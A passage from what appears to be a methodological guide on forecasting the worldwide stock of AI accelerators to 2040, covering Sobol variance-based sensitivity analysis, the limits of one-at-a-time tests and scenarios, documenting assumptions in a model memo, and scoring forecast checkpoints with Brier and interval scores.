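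These shares depend on how the forecaster measures the result. If it is measured in H100-equivalents instead of their logarithm, very high results dominate the variance. Power often limits those results, so its total share rises to more than half. Logarithms suit questions about proportional errors, but a utility planning for the largest possible load might care more about the absolute number.

#### How to estimate the shares

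Most models have no simple formula for variance shares, so forecasters estimate them from runs. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) describes the most popular design, by the statistician Andrea Saltelli:

1. Draw two independent samples of the inputs, A and B, with thousands of rows each.
2. For the input of interest, make a mixed sample by copying its values from A into B.
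3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the mixed sample.
4. Compare the results row by row.

A row in the mixed sample differs from its row in B only in the chosen input, so the size of the difference gives the total share. It has only the chosen input in common with its row in A, so any similarity between those results gives the first-order share. With averages taken over all rows, the estimates are:

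total share = average of (mixed − B)² / average of (A − B)²

first-order share = 2 × average of [A × (mixed − B)] / average of (A − B)²

The forecaster needs one mixed sample for each input. With four inputs, that means four mixed samples plus the two original ones. At 10,000 rows per sample, the six samples require 60,000 runs, which is quick for a model this small. *sensobol* (2021), a free package for the statistical language R, can generate the samples and calculate the shares.

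Because the estimates contain random error, an estimated first-order share can exceed the estimated total share, which is impossible for the true values. When that happens, the forecaster needs more rows before interpreting small differences.

#### Shares when inputs are correlated

Variance shares are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because learning about one input also reveals something about the other. One solution is to model the cause of the correlation as a separate input. In the illustrative model, a shared driver such as investment in AI could explain the whole correlation of 0.7 between chips and power, with the remaining errors in each independent. The shared driver would then account for about three-quarters of the variance. A forecaster who believed this version should spend more time studying future AI investment than either chip factories or power plants.

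### Why service life contributes so little

The chip-limited range of 0.1 to 10 billion reflects only uncertainty about shipments. Service life may also be uncertain, with an assumed 90% range of four to eight years. If shipments grow 20% a year, the lifetime formula gives a stock 1.48 times as large with an eight-year life as with a four-year life. Uncertainty about service life therefore gives the logarithm of the stock a standard deviation of ln(1.48) / 3.29 = 0.12, compared with 1.40 from shipments. Squaring both gives variances of 0.014 and 1.96, so service life accounts for only about 0.7% of the variance on the chip side.

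Service life accounts for a similarly small share of the variance in the final result, with a first-order share of about 0.5% and a total share of 0.8%. Sobol′ proved that fixing an input with a small total share usually causes little error. If a forecaster fixes service life at a value drawn from its distribution, the error has at least an even chance of being less than three times the total share, or about 2.5% of the variance. The total share is a better guide than the first-order share to which inputs can be fixed, because an input with a small first-order share can still matter through interactions.

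The conclusion depends on the assumptions that growth is fast and shipments are very uncertain. The table shows how much of the chip-side variance comes from service life under other assumptions, with service life still ranging from four to eight years.

| Shipments | Effect of 8 years instead of 4 | Shipments uncertain by (either way) | Share due to service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 20% a year | 1.5 times the stock | Factor of 10 | 0.7% |
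| Stay flat | 2 times | Factor of 10 | 2% |
| Grow 20% a year | 1.5 times | Factor of 1.5 | 19% |
| Stay flat | 2 times | Factor of 1.5 | 42% |
| Stopped three years ago, after growing 46% a year | 2.7 times | Factor of 1.5 | 60% |

Service life becomes important to a forecast when growth has slowed and forecasters know shipments well. Slower growth alone makes little difference to its importance while shipments remain uncertain by a factor of 10. A forecast made in 2039 for 2040 could meet both conditions if growth has slowed by then, because most of the relevant chips would already have shipped. A forecast made in 2026 for 2027 wouldn't, because recent growth has been too fast for old chips to matter much.

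### Comparison with one-at-a-time tests and scenarios

A one-at-a-time test needs only a few runs, but it measures each input's effect at only one set of values for the other inputs. The table shows how doubling or halving each limit changes the illustrative result. The middle column gives the change starting from the medians, and the right-hand column gives the change in the typical result across all draws when the limits are independent.

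| Change | One-at-a-time, from the medians | Across all draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limit doubled | +50% | +43% |
| Chip limit halved | −50% | −37% |
| Power limit doubled | 0% | +25% |
| Power limit halved | −25% | −29% |

When every input is at its median, doubling power has no effect because there is power to spare, as there was in the *Supply Capacity Model*. Across all draws, doubling power raises the typical result by 25%, because power is the binding limit in 40% of them.

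One-at-a-time tests also cover very few combinations of inputs. Saltelli (2016) calculated that in a model with ten inputs, these tests leave 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If each input can vary over the same distance, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube, and every one-at-a-time test falls within the largest sphere that fits inside it, which takes up only 0.25% of the cube. With the illustrative model's four inputs, the sphere takes up about 31%, but the tests still cover only a few lines within it.

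Saltelli recommends spreading runs as evenly as possible over all combinations of inputs, but *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that most applications still favor one-at-a-time tests. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers that used sensitivity or uncertainty analysis and found that 42% failed to explore the inputs properly.

A one-at-a-time test can still help find mistakes, such as the unexplained effect of capital in the *Supply Capacity Model*'s published table. That error would be hard to find from variance shares, which combine thousands of runs into a few percentages.

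Scenarios change several inputs together, so they can include interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss. But a scenario that combines extreme values can be very unlikely, as with Berkeley Lab's combined bounds. If shipments, gigawatts and efficiency gains are all at the top of their 90% ranges, the illustrative model gives 9.7 billion H100-equivalents, while the top of the result's own 90% range is 2.8 billion. If the limits are independent, about one draw in 1,600 exceeds 9.7 billion.

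Scenarios work best for questions about what would happen under a particular condition. *Measured from the feed* runs its simulation separately for three levels of demand. In one scenario, the volume and quality of AI videos stay at their 2026 levels. In the mass-adoption scenario, volume doubles in the first year and then grows 2.5-fold, fourfold and threefold in the next three, a 60-fold increase over four years. All three scenarios use the same technology path, so the differences between them come from demand. They don't show how much slower progress in chips would change the result, which the paper tests separately by changing one input at a time.

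### Precision that the inputs can't support

A simulation's results can be calculated to many decimal places even when its inputs are guesses. With 10,000 draws, random sampling leaves an error of about 1% in the illustrative model's typical result and half a percentage point in the probability that chips are the binding constraint. A million draws would reduce both errors tenfold but add no evidence about chips or power.

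Small choices about the inputs have much larger effects. If the forecaster meant 0.1 to 10 billion as an 80% range rather than a 90% range, the standard deviation would be 1.80 instead of 1.40, and the typical result would fall from 0.63 to 0.55 billion. The two are easy to confuse because Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for chip sales but used an 80% range (10th to 90th percentile) in its 2024 model.

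Epoch AI acknowledges that its parameter choices reflect both evidence and "our own guesses and intuitions". It publishes its correlations with a reason for each, so readers can replace the ones they disagree with. For example, it assumed a correlation of −0.7 between the growth of GPU efficiency and the length of training runs, because developers might train for longer if chips improve slowly. That assumption affects the size of the largest training run but not the world's stock of chips, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of total compute.

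The illustrative result is best reported as "about 0.6 billion, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 3 billion", since 0.628 billion would imply false precision. The top of the range deserves particular caution because it depends on the assumed correlation and the shape of the distributions as well as the input ranges.

### Doubts about the model itself

Wider input ranges can't correct a model that leaves out something important. The illustrative model sets no limit on spending, treats the world as a single pool of chips and power, and keeps each growth rate constant for 14 years. It can't produce a run in which a disaster stops chip production in 2033, however many draws the forecaster makes.

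Some of these doubts can be included in the model. For example, a forecaster who gives a long halt in production a 10% chance could include the halt in 10% of draws. This works when the event is specific enough to model and the forecaster has some basis for the probability. Otherwise, presenting the halt as a separate scenario is more honest than hiding an invented probability in the overall range.

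Feedback between inputs is harder to represent. In the illustrative model, a shortage of power doesn't change chip shipments. In reality, chipmakers might receive fewer orders if buyers had nowhere to plug in new chips, and utilities might build faster if buyers offered higher prices. A correlation can make chip shipments and power supply high or low together, but it can't represent these responses to a shortage. A forecaster who thinks this feedback matters needs a model in which one year's shortage changes the next year's investment.

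A second model with a different structure is a useful check on the first. To forecast the power demand of training runs, Epoch AI combined trends in training compute, chip efficiency and training duration. It also extrapolated past growth in power demand directly, because it was unsure how the three trends would interact. Limits on training duration might slow the growth of compute instead of leading developers to use more power. Two methods that share data and assumptions can be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may appear.

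Omitted details can also bias a result in different directions. *Measured from the feed* describes its estimates as a lower bound, partly because it doesn't model GPU memory or sudden bursts of training. But it also assigns each video to its own GPU and ignores batching, in which one GPU handles several requests together. This would tend to make the estimate too high, so whether the total is a true lower bound depends on which omissions have the larger effect. None of the simulation's input ranges account for this uncertainty.

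When two model structures give different results and the evidence doesn't favor either, the forecaster should report both. The illustrative model gives a typical result of 0.63 billion when chip production and power are the only limits, and about 0.5 billion when financing is a third. Averaging the two would hide how much the result depends on whether buyers can finance the chips that could be made and powered.

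## Writing the model memo

A model memo lets other people rerun a forecast, dispute its inputs and later check it against what happened. It matters more for forecasts to 2040 than for most, because the people who made them may have moved on long before anyone can check the result.

### What the memo contains

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | "Accelerators running worldwide on December 31, 2040, in H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed", not "AI compute in 2040" |
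| Date of the data | The last day each dataset covers and the day the forecaster downloaded it |
| Equations | Every formula, with starting values, the order of the steps and the version of the code |
| Assumption register | One entry for each input |
| Ranges | The probability each range covers and the quantity it describes |
| Correlations | Each assumed value and the reason for it |
| Omissions | What the model leaves out, and whether this makes the result too high or too low |
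| Results by input | How much of the uncertainty each input causes |
| Binding limit by year | The probability that chips, power or money is the limit in each year |
| Revision triggers | Events and thresholds that require an update |
| Checkpoints | Forecasts for the next year or two that a reader can score |

A report's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its data are. Smith and colleagues published Berkeley Lab's report in June 2026, but their chip shipment data ended in November 2025.

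Equations need to be detailed enough that two people using them would get the same answer. Smith and colleagues state in an appendix that servers retire a fixed number of years after they ship, but they don't explain how to apply this rule to yearly shipments when the service life is 5.5 years, as in their combined high case. The appendix also leaves out the value of the multiplier for a busy server's power.

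Ranges can be ambiguous too. "Four to eight years" could describe variation between chips, if 90% of them last that long, or the forecaster's uncertainty, if they are 90% sure that the average lifetime falls in that range. The memo has to specify which meaning applies.

### Measured, estimated and judged values

Each register entry should show how someone arrived at the number:

- **Measured:** someone counted or metered the quantity itself, as Delta's operators did when they replaced four of their A100s.
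- **Estimated:** someone calculated it from other data by a stated method, as Epoch AI did for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.
- **Judged:** someone chose it after considering the evidence, as with any figure for the power available in 2040.

A measured value can become a judged one when a forecaster applies it beyond what was measured. Smith and colleagues based their 20% figure for idle power on measurements of an H100 server but applied it to every AI server in the US through 2030, most of which did not exist yet. The register should mark the 20% as judged and list the measurements as evidence.

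These labels describe where a number came from, not how good it is. In the *Supply Capacity Model*, a "high" confidence rating means only that the value comes directly from a named source, so an outdated forecast could receive the top rating.

### Borrowed numbers

An entry for a number taken from another source should record the source's wording, the unit, the date, what the number covers and any conversion. For example, Dean lists a "total datacenter power requirement per H100e" of 550 watts for 2027. The same table has 100 million H100-equivalents and 62 gigawatts at the end of that year, but 100 million times 550 watts is 55 gigawatts.

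The 550-watt figure probably applies to chips made in 2027, not the whole fleet. Dean expected 60 million H100-equivalents to be made that year. At 550 watts each, they would need 33 gigawatts, which is exactly the increase in Dean's total power from 2026 to 2027. Using 550 watts as a fleet average would understate the power needed by 11%.

Recording the original definition could also have prevented the open model's most serious error, which was treating a compute forecast for one training run as the world's total stock of compute.

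### Four documentation standards

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the UK government's guide to checking analysis. Analysts who follow it log each assumption's effect, reliability, date and reason, along with who made it and who signed it off. They keep a separate log of decisions, such as dropping an input from the model. They can also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the results without a review.

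Formal checking mainly takes a second person's time, because the analyst must never be the one who does it. The Government Analysis Function wants the amount of checking to match the stakes, and accepts that a simple analysis with little influence doesn't need months of it. If there wasn't time for enough checks, the analyst should say so in a statement accompanying the results.

The UK's energy department trains reviewers on a model with deliberate errors. A compute forecaster could similarly test a reviewer by planting an error in the model, such as using the H100's speed with sparsity instead of its dense speed.

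**NUSAP.** NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), devised by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, provides a scale for rating an assumption's reliability. The Aqua Book's log has a place for reliability but no such scale. Pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for the evidence behind a number. Common criteria are how closely the data matches the quantity being estimated, how much data there is, how sound the method is and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

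Epoch AI's past sales estimates might score 3 for independent checks, because they could be compared with Nvidia's disclosure. Any figure for power in 2040 would score 0. The scores help readers see that two ranges of similar width can rest on very different evidence.

Pedigree scores are judgments, so several people should score each input separately. This takes a lot of work, and a low score doesn't tell the forecaster how much to widen the range, so scoring is worth the effort only for the few inputs that affect the result most.

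The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the quality of evidence separately from the probability of an outcome. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far it agrees. It defines separate likelihood terms for probabilities, including "likely" (66–100%), "very likely" (90–100%) and "unlikely" (0–33%).

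Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend matching the precision of a claim to the evidence. Authors who know only the direction of a change should give only the direction, and those who know its rough size should give an order of magnitude. A full probability distribution requires much stronger evidence. By this standard, a forecaster can defend a range for compute in 2040 but should be wary of publishing a full distribution.

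Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC hadn't updated the guidance since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

Readers also misunderstand the likelihood terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers understood the terms correctly, compared with 40% when the numerical range appeared beside the words. Some readers may have given their own opinion of the climate event instead of interpreting the sentence.

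"Unlikely" can also suggest that scientists disagree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, people took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean a probability of around 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

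Both sets of experiments tested how the public reads climate statements, and a utility's planners may read such statements better. Either way, a memo can avoid the problem by using numbers, as in "a 5% chance that the stock is below 0.1 billion".

**Sensitivity auditing.** Saltelli and colleagues developed this checklist for models that inform policy. It has seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using mathematics to make a weak argument look strong.
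2. Hunt for hidden assumptions.
3. Look for ranges that are too wide or too narrow.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the work transparent.
6. Make sure the model answers the right question.
7. Explore the full space of assumptions.

Under the third rule, an auditor would question Berkeley Lab's narrow range for shipments. Under the sixth, the auditor would object to using the lab's ranking of inputs by electricity use as a ranking by compute. Sensitivity auditing is the only one of the four standards that requires someone to ask whether the model should exist in its current form. An auditor can always find another assumption to challenge, so the forecaster and auditor should agree on a time limit.

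For most compute forecasts, a reasonable combination is an Aqua Book log for every input, pedigree scores for the three or four most important inputs, numerical probabilities, and one short audit by an outsider.

### Two published examples

Smith and colleagues list 18 sources in an appendix and label each by type, such as market research, news article or industry feedback. Six are a workshop or individual experts. For most of the experts, the appendix gives a job title, type of company and the topics they discussed, but no name. One engineer said that training servers may move to secondary clusters, which would lengthen their lives. The appendix shows that the assumed service life is based on market research, news articles and interviews, not on records of retired chips.

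The appendix is less useful for tracing a particular number, because it doesn't match sources to input values. It also omits the paper cited for the 20% idle power assumption, although the main reference list includes it. Outsiders can dispute the model's assumptions, but they can't fully rerun it without buying the shipment data from IDC.

Dean marks the sections on chip production and chip ownership "Status: Uncertain but informed" and says they depend little on the AI 2027 scenario, while the later sections depend heavily on the scenario's rapid AI progress. A reader who rejects the scenario therefore knows which sections to ignore.

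However, a label for a whole section can hide differences between its inputs. Dean's section on production assumes that AI will automate some chip design in 2027, raising average chip efficiency to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2. That assumption comes from the scenario and adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to the 60 million forecast for that year. Labels on individual inputs would have made its source clear.

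### A specimen memo

The sample memo describes the previous section's illustrative model, but with a separate range for 2027. A single growth rate for all 14 years would put 2027 shipments at 28 to 41 million H100-equivalents, while the recent trend suggests about 70 million. All the memo's values for 2027 and later are illustrative.

| Field | Service life | Shipments | Power available for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
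| Quantity | Average years from shipment to retirement | H100-equivalents sold worldwide each year | Most that AI data centers can draw in 2040, including cooling |
| Value and 90% range | 6 years (4–8) | 29 million in 2026 (19–44); 55 million in 2027 (35–85); then 11% growth a year (−11% to 36%) | 184 GW (92–368) |
| What the range describes | The fleet's average, not each chip's life | For 2026 and 2027, Epoch AI's published figure; after that, the average growth rate | The true value |
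| Kind of value | Judged | 2026 estimated, later years judged | Judged |
| Main evidence | Titan and Summit; AWS's A100s | Epoch AI's sales estimates | IEA outlook to 2035, extended to 2040 |
| Original definition | Years until the operator shut down the machine, or age of chips still in use | Chips ready for installation, some not yet running | Yearly electricity use of all data centers, in TWh |
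| Latest data | February 2026 | October 2026 | April 2026 |
| Pedigree (match, data, method, checks) | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2026: 3, 3, 2, 2; 2040: 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Effect of moving from bottom to top of range | Chip-limited stock 1.7 times as large | Chip-limited stock about 100 times as large, from growth after 2027 | Power-limited stock 4 times as large |
| Correlation | None assumed | 0.7 between the chip and power limits | 0.7 between the chip and power limits |
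| Known weakness | Owners keep chips longer in a shortage | No slump or factory loss | The source forecasts use, not the most that data centers could get |
| Revise if | A large cloud company reports an average outside 4–8 years | 2027 sales fall outside the range, or Epoch AI changes its past totals by over 25% | The IEA changes its 2035 Base Case by over 25% |
| Made by, checked by | Analyst A, reviewer B | Analyst A, reviewer B | Analyst C, reviewer B |

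The uncertainty statement for the same forecast could read:

> The simulation's median forecast is that about 0.9 billion H100-equivalents will be running worldwide at the end of 2040. There is a 90% chance that the number will be between 0.1 and 5 billion, with the remaining 10% split equally above and below that range. These probabilities depend on the judged inputs in the register. At the bottom of the range, the stock would be no larger than the total sold by the end of 2027. Growth in chip shipments after 2027 causes most of the uncertainty, and service life causes very little. Chips are the binding limit in 2040 in 66% of runs, and power is in 34%. The model assumes that the two limits tend to be high or low together, because strong demand would bring investment in both. If they were independent, the top of the range would be about 3 billion. The model has no limit on spending and treats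 the world as a single pool of chips and power, which probably makes the result too high. It also leaves out a long halt in chip production. But the assumed growth in shipments may be too low, because Epoch AI's 2024 forecast implied about 500 million H100-equivalents by 2030. The data run to October 2026, and the forecast will need an update before any use after June 30, 2028.

### Scoring the forecast in 2028

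Checkpoints can show in 2028 whether the inputs to a 2040 forecast are on track, before the forecast itself can be scored. The memo should name the source that will be used to check each one and the date of the check. The outcomes in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Forecast | Source on June 30, 2028 | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold in 2027 | 55 million (35–85) | Epoch AI's database | 70 million |
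| Electricity used by all data centers in 2027 | 630 TWh (540–740) | The IEA's latest estimate | 780 TWh |
| AWS says by the end of 2027 that it has begun retiring A100 servers | 30% chance | AWS's public statements | No |

The electricity forecast comes from assuming steady growth between the IEA's figures for 2025 and 2030, with a judged range around the result.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

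For a 90% range, the interval score rewards narrow ranges and penalizes misses. Measured on logarithms, it is:

score = ln(top / bottom) + 20 × distance outside the range

The distance is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, or zero if the outcome is inside the range. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. The score is most useful for comparing the forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, within a factor of 1.5.

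| Sales in 2027 | Score for the specimen (35–85 million) | Score for the trend (47–105 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 70 million | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 million | 4.1 | 0.8 |

If sales reach 70 million, both ranges contain the outcome, but the trend scores slightly better because its range is narrower. The specimen scores much better if growth slows sharply.

A few good scores don't prove that the forecaster's ranges are wide enough. If three independent ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, all three will contain it 73% of the time. If each has only a 60% chance, all three will still contain it 22% of the time.

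The power checkpoint is also an imperfect test. Data centers' electricity use equals the power available to them only if power was the binding limit. If something else was the limit, more power may have been available, so their use is only a minimum.

Scorers should save a copy of the data they use, because estimates for past years change. Smith and colleagues lowered Berkeley Lab's figures for recent years, mainly because the reported numbers of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 had fallen and because they revised their assumptions about inference servers.

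The same scorer could check Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents and 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027. Dean gave no range, so the scorer could report the size of the error but not whether the forecast was overconfident. The scorer couldn't check Berkeley Lab's forecast of 464 terawatt-hours for 2028 until 2029. Berkeley Lab's reference case also has US data center electricity use growing 29% in 2026, which the scorer could check sooner.

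A checkpoint result should change the 2040 forecast only as much as the model implies. If 2027 sales were 70 million instead of 55 million and later growth stayed the same, the chip-limited stock in 2040 would be 27% larger. Chips are the binding limit in about two-thirds of runs, so the typical result would rise by about 17%, which is small compared with the forecast's range, which spans a factor of nearly 50.

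The forecaster should keep the old version of the memo and record whether each change reflects new data, a corrected error or a different judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people stay too close to earlier estimates and that groups become overconfident once they agree. They suggest team members write down their own views before discussion. When a team revises a forecast, each person could also choose a new range before looking at the old one.
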